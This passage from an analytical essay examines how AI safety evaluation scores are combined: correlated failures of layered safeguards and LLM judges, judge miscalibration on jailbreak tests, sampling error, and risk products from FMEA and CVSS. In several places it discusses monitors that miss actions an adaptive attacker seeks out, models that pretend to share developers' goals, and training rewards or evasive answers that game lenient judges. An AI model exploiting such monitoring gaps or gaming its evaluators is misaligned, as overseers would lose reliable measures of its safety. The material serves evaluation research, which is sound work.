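| 1 | 90.0% | 10.0% |

Positive dependence raises the chance that both components pass and the chance that both fail by the same number of percentage points. Multiplying pass rates then makes the system look less safe than it is, giving 81.0% when the true rate is 83.7%. Multiplying failure rates makes it look safer than it is, and the proportional error is far larger, because the true rate of joint failure is nearly four times the 1% that the product gives. The error is therefore most dangerous when an operator relies on one safeguard to catch what another misses.

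The gap widens as the number of safeguards grows. Twenty safeguards that each hold 95% of the time have a product of 0.36, but the true probability that all twenty hold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95. Although the minimum rule is the strictest of the power means, it gives 0.95, the most optimistic possible estimate of how often all twenty hold. That estimate is correct only if the other safeguards never fail unless the weakest one also fails.

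### Multiplying averages or multiplying task by task

An evaluator who scores every task on every dimension can combine the scores within each task and then average over tasks, which avoids assuming that the dimensions are independent. Most composite scores average each dimension over tasks first, which discards the information about which failures occur on the same task.

Suppose two systems each complete 100 tasks, and a judge checks every task for harmful content and for leaks of private data. Each system passes each check on 80 tasks. System J fails both checks on the same 20 tasks, while System K fails one check on 20 tasks and the other on a different 20.

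| System | Average on each check | Product of the averages | Geometric mean of the averages | Tasks that pass both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 80% |
| K | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 60% |

Any formula that starts from the averages gives J and K the same score, although K fails on twice as many tasks. J's failures may be worse, since each involves both harmful content and a leak. Which system is safer depends on whether an operator cares more about how many tasks go wrong or how badly each one does.

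Multiplying the scores for each task and then averaging over tasks can give either a higher or a lower result than multiplying the averages, as J and K show. Taking the geometric mean for each task and then averaging never gives a higher result than the geometric mean of the averages. The same is true of the harmonic mean and the minimum. Under these three rules, averaging over tasks first therefore tends to raise a system's score, because success on one task can offset failure on another before the dimensions are combined. Under the arithmetic mean, the order makes no difference.

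*Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) measures how the pairing of component values affects a multiplicative score. The paper scores two models that predict whether borrowers will repay loans on accuracy, explainability and robustness, using 21 increasingly severe levels of a stress test. One version of the score takes the geometric mean of the three values at each level and averages the 21 results. The other averages the geometric mean over all 9,261 combinations of the three measures' levels, which breaks the link between them. The matched version was higher by 0.022 to 0.025, about a third of the width of the score's confidence interval, because all three measures tend to fall as the stress increases. With the arithmetic mean, the two versions agreed.

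Evaluators can't combine scores task by task if each dimension has its own prompts. A jailbreak test and a test of harmless questions, for example, share no tasks, so there is no joint pass rate to compare with the product of their scores. The product is then not a probability, though it may still be useful as a penalty for weak components.

### How often do safeguards fail together?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual argument for layered defences as a claim about arithmetic. If the layers fail independently, the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of their miss rates. Otherwise, that figure needs correcting by an amount that depends on how often real safeguards fail together.

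Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine correlated failures among the methods used or proposed for making AI systems behave as intended. They begin with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.0000000001. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the probability is 0.1, so using all ten techniques is no safer than using one.

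They then compare seven techniques against seven conditions that could make a technique fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Three techniques that fit easily into current training share almost all of these weaknesses: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI model, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three build on the same kind of pretrained model and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it.

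Other combinations, such as debate and representation engineering, share fewer weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the internal patterns that drive a model's behavior. In Dung and Mai's table, the only weakness they clearly share is that a model may carry its safety training over to new situations in dangerous ways. That weakness affects six of the seven techniques.

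Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it does not measure correlations. Two techniques that share a weakness may still fail on different occasions. But Dung and Mai's advice to favor techniques that fail differently from existing ones follows from the arithmetic. If the first technique fails 10% of the time, adding another that fails in exactly the same cases leaves the rate at which both fail at 10%. Adding an independent technique that fails 30% of the time lowers it to 3%.

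Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards fail together when they check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. Some of the safeguards were language models acting as judges, and another was a set of fixed rules that search the text of an action for dangerous patterns. Two judges that each missed about 10% of the dangerous actions would have let about 1% past them both if their errors were independent, but they let about 5% past, a correlation of about 0.4. A judge paired with the fixed rules let just over 1% past, close to the product of their individual miss rates.

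This suggests that safeguards that work in different ways fail together less often than similar ones, but Yang did not show that the rules and the judges are independent. His tests also included no attacker who adapts to the defences. Such an attacker would look for actions that both safeguards miss, and could find them even if they are rare in a fixed test set. The rules also worked poorly outside the areas they were written for, missing more than half of the dangerous actions in one unfamiliar collection.

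Yang also found that a safeguard can improve without making the whole system safer. Adding rules for cloud computing cut the rule set's misses by a fifth under his stricter definition of a miss. But at least one judge in any group of three would already have caught each additional dangerous action that the new rules stopped. A product of miss rates would have fallen by a fifth, even though the rules and three judges together let through the same actions as before.

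Safeguards can fail together even without a common flaw, because some prompts are harder than others. Suppose half of all attacks are easy and half are hard. Two safeguards catch every easy attack, and each independently misses 20% of the hard ones, so each misses 10% of attacks overall. Both miss 20% × 20% = 4% of the hard attacks, which is 2% of all attacks. That is twice the 1% given by multiplying their overall miss rates. Yang estimated that difficulty accounts for between a third and three fifths of the judges' excess joint failures, depending on how he measured it, but concluded that his data could not settle the share.

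Software engineers met the same problem decades earlier in N-version programming, where several teams write separate programs for the same job and the programs vote on the result. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found that the programs did not fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the test with 48 programs written by AI systems. It reports 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faults came from a few weaknesses in the programs' shared specification. Majority voting still lowered the average number of failures substantially, but by less than multiplying the individual failure rates would predict.

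Safety engineers deal with this by adding a separate term for common causes. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, considers two protective barriers and one event that can defeat both. If the common cause strikes with probability c, and the barriers otherwise fail independently with probabilities q₁ and q₂, then:

probability that both fail = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

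If two barriers each have a 1% probability of failure, the product is 0.01%. A common cause that disables both with a probability of 0.1% raises the total to about 0.11%, eleven times as much. Improving either barrier hardly helps, because nearly all of the risk comes from the common cause. The paper recommends barriers that use different technologies, signals or power sources. For AI safeguards, the closest equivalent may be to avoid judges built on similar models, although Yang found no clear benefit from mixing judges from different companies.

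### Errors from a shared test sample

Even if the components measure different things, an evaluator's estimates of them can be wrong in the same direction. If a test sample contains unusually easy cases, several component scores may be too high. Their errors then add up in the composite instead of partly cancelling.

Sokolov and colleagues estimate this effect with a paired bootstrap. The evaluator draws a random sample from the original test cases, allowing repeats, and recalculates every component on that sample. After 2,000 repetitions, the evaluator can see how much the components vary and whether they vary together. Drawing separate samples for each component would remove the link between them, which amounts to assuming that their errors are independent.

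The researchers tested both approaches on simulated data with a known true score. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true score in 95% of repetitions. Across nine scenarios, the paired bootstrap intervals contained it in 94.1% to 97.1% of repetitions, compared with 80.2% to 99.8% for intervals based on separate samples. The separate-sample intervals were too narrow when the errors were positively correlated and needlessly wide when they were negatively correlated.

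They also derive a formula for the size of the error. Let R be the width of the correct interval divided by the width under assumed independence:

R² = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is a weighted average of the correlations between the errors, and m is the effective number of components. m equals the actual number of components when all contribute equally to the uncertainty, and is close to 1 when one contributes nearly all of it. With three equal contributions and an average correlation of 0.3, R is 1.26, so an interval calculated by assuming independence is 21% too narrow. To be sure that a three-component interval is at most 5% too narrow, an evaluator would need every correlation to be 0.054 or lower.

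In a geometric mean with equal weights, each component contributes to the score's uncertainty according to its relative error, which is its standard error divided by its value. A weak component therefore dominates the uncertainty as well as the score. Suppose an evaluator measures each component of Systems A and B on 100 prompts, and all the errors correlate at 0.3. System B has five components of 0.7, so m is 5, and assuming independence makes its interval 33% too narrow. System A has one component of 0.1 and four of 0.9. Its weak component contributes so much of the uncertainty that m is only about 2, and the same assumption makes the interval 12% too narrow. Ignoring the correlation therefore understates uncertainty more for a balanced system than for one with a single very weak component.

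Sokolov and colleagues apply the method to two examples in which they multiply the scores of two linked stages. The first combines two credit models tested on the same 300 loan applicants. The models score 0.913 and 0.906, for a product of 0.827, and their errors correlate at 0.71. The correct interval for the product runs from 0.787 to 0.867. Assuming independence gives 0.796 to 0.857, which is 23.6% too narrow. With a pass mark of 0.79, the system passes on the narrower interval, which lies entirely above the mark, but the correct interval extends below the mark and leaves the result undecided.

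The second example simulates an AI agent that acts on someone's behalf. One check authorizes each action beforehand, and another verifies it afterwards. The stages score 0.937 and 0.862, their product is 0.808, and their errors have a correlation of 0.31. Assuming the stages are independent makes the product's interval 11.0% too narrow. Ignoring the correlations between components within each stage has a larger effect, making the stage intervals 12% to 20% too narrow. The formula also applies to safety benchmarks, but the percentages may not, because neither example tests a language model.

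Assuming independence can also make an interval too wide. When the researchers averaged the credit models' results over a range of stress levels, the intervals for the geometric mean were 1.9% and 3.1% too wide. The robustness test in this analysis swaps high and low values of each input, and its errors were negatively correlated with those of the explainability measure. When the researchers replaced the swaps with random noise in the agent example, every interval that assumed independence became too narrow, by 2.5% to 21.8%. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for correlation by widening every interval by a standard amount, because whether an interval is too wide or too narrow can depend on the choice of test.

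Correlated errors can help when ranking two systems. If both systems face the same prompts, an unusually easy sample tends to raise both scores, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of the error. With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5 between the two composites, the standard error of the difference is 29% smaller than with separate samples. The evaluator gets this benefit only by calculating the uncertainty of the difference directly, because comparing two separate intervals ignores the correlation.

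Under the minimum rule, correlations between components normally don't affect the interval, because only the lowest component determines the score. This holds for System A, whose lowest component is far below the others. It doesn't hold for System B, whose components are all tied, because a slightly different sample can change which one is lowest. Sokolov and colleagues increased the noise in the robustness test until robustness and accuracy were about equal. For the two credit models, the bootstrap interval for the minimum was then 27% and 23% narrower than the one from their formula, and neither method is guaranteed to be valid at a tie. They advise evaluators in that position to look at each component's interval instead.

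## What goes wrong when a component is badly calibrated or noisy?

System A handles only 10% of adversarial prompts safely, so its jailbreak component should be 0.1. Suppose the judge misses half of the harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. It then counts 45% of the attacks as successful instead of 90%, and the component rises to 0.55. With the other four components at 0.9, the geometric mean is 0.82 instead of 0.58. The formula applies little damping because the judge's errors have already raised the low score.

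The table compares Systems A and B when the same lenient judge scores the fifth component of both. B's true value on that component is 0.7, but the judge scores it 0.85.

| Rule | A, accurate judge | A, lenient judge | B, accurate judge | B, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Geometric mean | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
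| Minimum rule | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With the lenient judge, only the minimum rule still ranks B first, and even A's lowest component, at 0.55, appears to clear the required 0.5. The leniency inflates A's score more under the stricter rules, by 0.09 under the arithmetic mean, 0.24 under the geometric mean and 0.45 under the other two.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful answers that it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. If a is the true attack success rate, then:

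observed rate = s × a + f × (1 − a)

Solving for a gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* uses to check its results:

a = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

For System A, this gives 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, which restores the component to 0.1.

The first equation also implies that an uncorrected component always lies between 1 − s and 1 − f. If the sensitivity s is 0.90 and the false-positive rate f is 0.12, every system gets a component between 0.10 and 0.88. A lenient judge therefore limits the penalty for complete failure, much as a high floor does.

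The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of s and f. Suppose an evaluator checks 80 of System A's answers by hand and finds that 72 are harmful and that the judge flagged 36 of those. The estimated sensitivity is 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.38 to 0.62. At the upper end, the corrected component is 0.27 and the geometric mean is 0.71. At the lower end, the formula gives an attack success rate above 100%, which the evaluator would have to cap at 100%, making both the component and the geometric mean 0.

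Correcting a score with error rates from another data set can be worse than not correcting it. The type of judge used in the jailbreak study has a false-positive rate of about 12% on its own validation set. For ten of the twelve models, the judge counted fewer than 12% of plain harmful requests as successful, so correcting for that rate would give those models negative attack success rates.

The study instead assumes a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and correcting for even these error rates removes one of its findings. Before the correction, jailbreak templates appeared to raise the log-odds of success by 0.33 more for small models than for large ones. After the correction, the difference is 0.03.

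### Are judges least reliable on weak systems?

The same study has evidence that judges do worst where a product score is most sensitive to their errors. One person rechecked about 80 replies per model, and the study measured agreement with the judge using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.91 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, where 9% of attacks with jailbreak templates succeeded, and 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, where 71% did. Across the twelve models, the correlation between kappa and the attack success rate was −0.96. The judge's confidence poorly predicted its agreement with the human reviewer.

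Kappa also depends on how common harmful replies are, but that probably doesn't explain the pattern. A judge with a constant sensitivity of 90% and false-positive rate of 5% would have a kappa of about 0.61 if 5% of replies were harmful and 0.85 if 40% were, but the study found the opposite trend. A more likely cause is that weak models often write confused replies. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 31% of replies were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance.

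The finding still has serious limits. Most of the weaker models were also smaller and ran locally in compressed form, while the larger ones ran on hosted services, so the study can't separate these factors. Kappa also doesn't show whether the judge was too lenient or too harsh. For a robust model, 80 replies are very few. A typical sample of that size from Gemini-2.5-Pro would contain four or five successful attacks, so one disagreement would lower kappa from 1 to about 0.9, and a second could lower it to about 0.7. That much noise should weaken the correlation, so a value as strong as −0.96 is surprising. The finding needs replication with more human labels.

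### An audit of judges under attack

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected far more labels. They ran five attack methods on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. A first judge flagged harmful replies, and people then rated those replies from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful.

Of 6,642 flagged replies, people rated only 1,437 as harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the other way round, but its counts, and its remark that higher ratings were rarer, support 22%.)

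The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time. The judges did little better than that. One was right about 45% of one model's replies to plain requests and 58% of another's. Changing the threshold at which a judge calls a reply harmful didn't help much, because the judges' scores barely separated harmful replies from harmless ones.

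The audit covers mostly hard cases, because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify. These figures therefore don't mean that judges are wrong about half of all replies. The audit also has no labels for the replies that the first judge rated safe, so it doesn't measure how many harmful answers that judge missed, which is the error in the System A example.

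A judge that flags harmless replies makes the opposite error, which can also be large. If only 22% of flagged replies are harmful, an observed attack success rate of 45% falls to about 10% (0.45 × 0.22), and the component rises from 0.55 to 0.90. The lenient judge also gave 0.55, but for a system whose true component was 0.1. An evaluator who sees 0.55 can't tell these two systems apart without the judge's error rates.

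Schwinn and colleagues' correction is to multiply by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. It removes false alarms but doesn't add back missed harms. Precision also depends on how common harmful replies are, so a figure from one model may not apply to another.

False alarms build up when an attacker tries many times. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and evaluators usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any reply. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one when it scores 1,000 of them. In one comparison in the audit, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before the correction and the lowest after it.

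Adding more judges is not a reliable fix, because they tend to fail on the same replies. The average of several judges' scores did not clearly match the human ratings, and on some requests almost all the judges agreed but were wrong. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%. A component based on those requests would be more accurate but narrower, and it could leave out subtle harms such as propaganda.

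### When the judge is not the problem

A component score can be wrong even if no judge is involved. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) evaluated Llama 4 on BBQ, a test of social bias. Llama 4 often reasons at length before it answers a multiple-choice question. Its BBQ score rose from 76.7% to 93.0% when the scoring software took the last answer in the text instead of the first.

A component's score can also depend on the format of the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, on 42.1% of multiple-choice items and 75.0% of the same items in open-ended form. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and 60.0%, so which model looks safer depends on the format. In a geometric mean with four other components at 0.9, Opus would get 0.77 with the multiple-choice score and 0.87 with the open-ended score. If the sycophancy component had to reach 0.5, Opus would pass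 only in the open-ended format. Some of the gap between formats may come from the scoring, because a language model judged the open-ended answers while software extracted the multiple-choice ones.

Gringras also compared a language-model judge with a simpler scorer that looks for typical refusal phrases. The simple scorer would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, DeepSeek appeared to drop 14 points under the simple scorer but rose nearly 4 under the judge.

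Even correct labels may not measure what the evaluator wants. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, examined benchmarks for judging whether a pictured scene makes a request dangerous. In one widely used set, the unsafe images tend to be larger. Labeling an image unsafe whenever its longest side exceeds 640 pixels gives the right answer 82.3% of the time, and six of the seven commercial models they tested did no better. A system could therefore get a component score of 0.82 on this benchmark without assessing danger at all. Checking the labels by hand wouldn't reveal this, because the labels can be correct.

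Barrios and Barrios also give an example of a badly placed threshold. A user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains, once from above a rail yard and once while standing on the track. Qwen3.5-2B gave the first scene an 8.5% probability of being unsafe and the second 26.9%. It ranked the scenes correctly but labelled both safe because its threshold was 50%. LFM2.5-VL-3B labelled the track scene unsafe. But when the researchers asked both models for camera settings without mentioning safety, neither warned about the track. A component based on labels would credit LFM2.5-VL-3B for recognizing a danger that it didn't warn the user about.

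### Small samples and false zeros

Testing on a finite number of prompts adds random error, even with a perfect judge. For a pass rate p measured on n independent prompts, the standard error relative to p is √((1 − p) / (n × p)). With 400 prompts, this relative error is 22% for a pass rate of 0.05 and under 2% for 0.9.

As with System A, most of a product's uncertainty usually comes from its weakest component. If one component scores 0.05 and four score 0.9, each measured on 400 prompts, the raw product has a relative error of about 22%. Taking the fifth root divides that relative error by five, so the geometric mean is 0.50 with a standard error of about 0.02. The weak component accounts for 98% of the variance of the geometric mean, but only 12% of the variance of the arithmetic mean.

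An evaluator with 2,000 prompts should therefore use most of them on the weak component. The error in the geometric mean is smallest with about 1,530 prompts on that component and 117 on each strong one, which gives a relative error of 2.5%, compared with 4.4% for an equal split. The evaluator needs a pilot test to find out which component is weak, and 117 prompts may be too few to cover a broad dimension.

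With very few prompts, the weak component may score exactly zero. A system with a true pass rate of 5% has a 36% chance of passing none of 20 prompts. The table shows the effect on its composite scores if the other four components are known to be 0.9.

| Prompts passed out of 20 | Probability | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.58 | 0.74 |
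| 3 or more | 8% | 0.63 or more | 0.75 or more |

The true geometric mean is 0.50, but false zeros would lower its average over many repetitions of this test to about 0.35. The arithmetic mean would average 0.73, its true value. The evaluator would need at least 59 prompts to keep the chance of a false zero below 5%.

Zero passes in 20 is also compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true pass rate of up to 14%, which would give a geometric mean of 0.62. For a component this weak, a false zero may not change a decision to reject the system. It matters more in a ranking, where one lucky pass in 20 moves a system from last place, with a score of zero, to a score of 0.50.

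### The minimum rule reads too low

Noise biases the score downward under the minimum rule. Suppose a system has ten components whose true values are all 0.8, and the evaluator measures each on 400 prompts, which gives a standard error of 0.02. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, but the composite score is always the lowest one. If the errors are independent, its expected value is about 0.77, or 1.54 standard errors below the true value.

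The expected minimum falls to 0.74 with 100 prompts per component, and is 0.76 with 400 prompts but twenty components. Smaller samples and more components both make the system look worse, though it hasn't changed. The effect is weaker when the errors are positively correlated, because the estimates then tend to rise and fall together.

This bias can reverse a decision. With a pass mark of 0.78, the system's true score on every component is high enough to pass, but all ten estimates reach the mark only 18% of the time. The geometric mean of the same estimates passes more than 99% of the time, because averaging cancels most of the noise.

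The bias mainly affects balanced systems. A system with nine components at 0.95 and one at 0.775 has an expected minimum of 0.775, because noise almost never makes another component the lowest. On average, this system scores slightly higher than the balanced system, although its true minimum is lower. System A's minimum is also almost unbiased. The minimum rule is therefore most accurate when a system has one clear weakness.

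### How repeatable is an overall safety score?

A composite can be unstable even if an evaluator tests thousands of prompts, because a different choice of benchmarks might rank the models differently. Gringras estimated this stability with a generalizability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between the models. The rest comes from the particular benchmarks and scaffolds in the study.

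His estimate of the coefficient was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. The underlying figures imply that lasting differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, compared with about 4.5 points for variation due to the choice of tests. Much of that variation arises because different models do well on different benchmarks. The projected coefficient rises to 0.51 with twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds instead of four of each.

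The interval is wide because only five models had complete data. Reasonable changes to the analysis produced estimates from 0 to 0.58, and every interval included 0. The data therefore give no safe basis for assuming that a composite is reliable, but they don't show that it is unreliable. Gringras draws the same conclusion and argues against basing deployment decisions on a single composite. He already objected to composites on principle, and the estimate supports that position.

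His paper does list an overall safe rate for each model, but there is reason to compare these rates cautiously. Four of the six models score between 66.8% and 70.5%, too close to rank if the choice of tests alone can move a score by several points. Gemini 3 Pro leads with 89.2%, but that figure excludes sycophancy, the benchmark on which the other five models did worst.

The coefficient applies to an arithmetic mean. A geometric mean would depend more on sycophancy, where scores were lowest and varied most between models. Removing the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimated coefficient from 0.25 to 0.58, so a geometric mean might well be less repeatable, but the study doesn't test this.

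### Rewards for inflating the lowest component

Under the geometric mean, a small gain in System A's weak component raises the score nine times as much as an equal gain in a strong component, whether the system gets safer or the measurement gets more lenient. Improving A's true jailbreak resistance from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the geometric mean from 0.58 to 0.67. Without any change to the system, switching to the judge that misses half of the harmful answers raises it from 0.58 to 0.82.

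Developers can inflate the score without meaning to. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of System A, all with a true jailbreak resistance of 0.1, tests each on 100 prompts and keeps the one with the best result. By luck alone, that version will have a measured resistance of about 0.15, which adds 0.05 to the geometric mean. Picking the best of ten results in the same way for a component with a true value of 0.9 adds less than 0.01. Either choice adds about 0.01 to the arithmetic mean.

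The problem may be worse if a developer uses the product of the component scores as a training reward. Suppose a model answers 1% of adversarial prompts safely, and the judge mistakes 5% of its harmful answers for safe ones. Out of 10,000 answers, about 100 are safe and 495 are harmful answers that the judge missed. If an answer judged harmful gets 0 for safety, only those 595 answers can receive a reward above 0. About 83% of them are harmful, so training would mostly reinforce harmful answers that the judge mistakes for safe ones.

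With a sum, the same harmful answers would earn the safety bonus, but the other 9,405 would still earn rewards for their other qualities, so less of the training would depend on the judge's mistakes. However, a sum also rewards useful answers that are openly harmful. The product becomes less risky as the model improves. Once half of the answers are safe, about 95% of those the judge accepts really are safe.

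Research on attacks gives some evidence of what happens when people optimize against a judge, although attackers want replies to be rated harmful and developers want the opposite. The Best-of-N attack keeps the reply that a judge scores as most harmful, and much of its apparent success was due to the judge's false alarms. Schwinn and colleagues also tracked several attacks during optimization, including one that uses the judge's verdicts as its training signal. Human ratings of harm stayed about the same, and the judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, so this is more evidence that the optimization was wasted than that it exploited the judges' errors.

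Judges can also err in the developer's favor for superficial reasons. Schwinn and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

A model can also raise one part of a safety score by becoming evasive. The BBQ test has ambiguous questions, where the correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information, and questions that can be answered from the passage. When Gringras added a critic that checked the models' answers for bias and other faults, accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 96.8% to 98.6%, but accuracy on the others fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A score based only on the ambiguous questions would have improved.

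## When does multiplying hide a danger instead of exposing it?

Multiplication exposes a weak dimension only if low values are bad. In a risk score, low values are good, so one small factor pulls the whole score down and can hide a serious danger. For example, converting each component x of Systems A and B to a risk, r = 1 − x, gives System A four risks of 0.1 and one of 0.9, and System B five risks of 0.3.

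| Rule applied to the risks | System A | System B | Riskier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.26 | 0.30 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.16 | 0.30 | B |
| Highest risk | 0.90 | 0.30 | A |

The geometric mean of the safety components put A below B, but the geometric mean of the risks makes A look about half as risky as B. The arithmetic mean gives the same ranking either way, because the average risk is 1 minus the average safety. A geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so it is stricter for safety components and more lenient for risks. An evaluator who switches from a sum to a product to catch weak dimensions, but forgets to subtract the attack success rates from 1, hides those weaknesses even more.

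Multiplying risk scores hides a danger most completely when one of them is 0. If a system never refuses a harmless request, its over-refusal risk is 0, so its overall risk is also 0, even if nine in ten jailbreak attempts succeed.

### The risk priority number

Engineers met this problem long before AI evaluators did, in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team using FMEA lists the ways a product or process could fail and decides which to deal with first. It rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection, where 10 means very hard to detect. Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number (RPN), which runs from 1 to 1,000. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, describes the common practice of working on the problem with the largest RPN.

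A catastrophic fault rated 10, 2 and 2 has an RPN of 40. A minor one rated 4, 5 and 5 has an RPN of 100, so the team would fix the minor fault first. The ratings add up to 14 in both cases, but for a given total, a product is highest when the factors are equal. Multiplying therefore favors balanced ratings. This is usually the aim in a safety score, but in a risk score it gives evenly moderate problems priority over extreme ones.

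Quality Digest's *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual Major Advance* (2020) compares two faults that both occur often, with an occurrence rating of 8. The first has a severity of 10 and a detection rating of 3, and the second has a severity of 3 and a detection rating of 10. Multiplying the three ratings gives both faults a risk priority number (RPN) of 240. Yet the first could kill a customer in the few cases that inspectors missed, while the second could only annoy one, even though inspectors would miss most cases.

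Ties like this are common because only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as an RPN. Slides by AIAG and VDA (2019), the two industry bodies behind the current automotive handbook, use an RPN of 80 as their example of a value that does not distinguish between different faults. Twenty-one combinations of ratings produce that value, with severities from 1 to 10.

*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* calls the method "seriously flawed", partly because it produces these duplicates and partly because it treats ranks as quantities. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* also objects to multiplying ranks, and the same objection applies to judges' ratings.

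This objection affects which fault should come first. If the ratings are proportional to real harm, frequency and the chance of escaping detection, then 40 and 100 correctly compare the expected harm of the two faults, and the minor one deserves priority. If each step on a scale instead stands for a tenfold change, the ratings are logarithms, expected harm depends on their sum, and the two faults tie at 14. Without knowing what the ratings mean, a team can't tell whether the fault with the higher RPN is the larger risk.

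Automotive practice moved away from the RPN in stages. According to Quality Digest, the older approach already required attention to any fault with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. In a 2009 standard, the engineering body SAE played down RPN thresholds as the main reason for action. The joint handbook that AIAG (2019) announced then replaced the RPN with tables of action priorities.

These tables assign a priority to each combination of ratings, giving the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. The designers could therefore choose the priority of a severe but rare fault directly instead of taking it from a formula. A severe fault doesn't automatically get the highest priority, because the other two ratings also count. The RPN is still used outside the car industry, for example in *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, a study of how a hospital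 handles tissue samples during surgery.

### Multiplying the complements

An evaluator can keep the multiplication and avoid this fault by multiplying 1 − r for each risk and subtracting the result from 1:

R = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

R is never lower than the highest single risk. It is 0.93 for System A and 0.83 for System B, so A is again the riskier system. If the risks are probabilities of independent events, R is the probability that at least one of the events happens. If the events tend to coincide, R needs a correction, as does the product of pass rates for safeguards.

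R is 1 minus the raw product of the safety components, so, as with the raw product, many small risks can give the same score as one large risk. Once one risk is high, changes in the smaller risks also have little effect on R. Removing one of System A's 0.1 risks entirely lowers R by less than 0.01, while cutting the 0.9 risk to 0.8 lowers it by 0.07.

Whether to multiply the risks or their complements depends on how the harm happens. If harm requires several failures together, their probabilities multiply. A defective part, for example, hurts a customer only if the defect occurs and inspectors miss it. If any one failure is enough, the complements multiply. A system that leaks private data has done harm even if it resists every jailbreak, so a low jailbreak risk should not reduce the leak's contribution to the score.

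### Both kinds of product in one security score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10, has both kinds of multiplication in its version 3.1. The US National Vulnerability Database sets out the formulas in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. The impact part covers the loss of confidentiality, integrity (protection against tampering) and availability:

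impact sub-score = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)

Each loss counts as 0.56 if it is high, 0.22 if it is low and 0 if there is none. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones.

| Losses | Arithmetic mean | Raw product | CVSS rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One high, two none | 0.19 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Three low | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| Three high | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.91 |

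Of these, only the CVSS rule ranks a single high loss above three low ones. Taking the largest loss would also do this, but it would give one high loss the same score as three high losses.

To measure how easy a flaw is to exploit, CVSS multiplies four factors: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether a user must take part. Ordinary multiplication suits this part better, because an attacker has to overcome every obstacle.

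The formula then adds the two parts. For a flaw whose effects stay within one security authority, it multiplies the impact sub-score by 6.42, adds the exploitability score, caps the total at 10 and rounds up to one decimal place. Exploitability runs from about 0.12 for the hardest attack to 3.89 for the easiest. A flaw with three high losses therefore scores 9.8 if the attack is the easiest and 6.0 if it is the hardest. If CVSS multiplied the two parts, the hardest attack would score 97% lower than the easiest.

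Adding limits the discount, but a severe flaw can still rank below a modest one. A flaw with three low losses and the easiest attack scores 7.3, compared with 6.0 for one with three high losses and the hardest attack. Attackers tend to prefer easy targets, so this order may be right for a team deciding what to repair this week, but it is less suitable for an operator who faces one determined attacker. The formula's only absolute veto is harmless, because it gives a score of 0 to flaws that have no impact, however easy they are to exploit.

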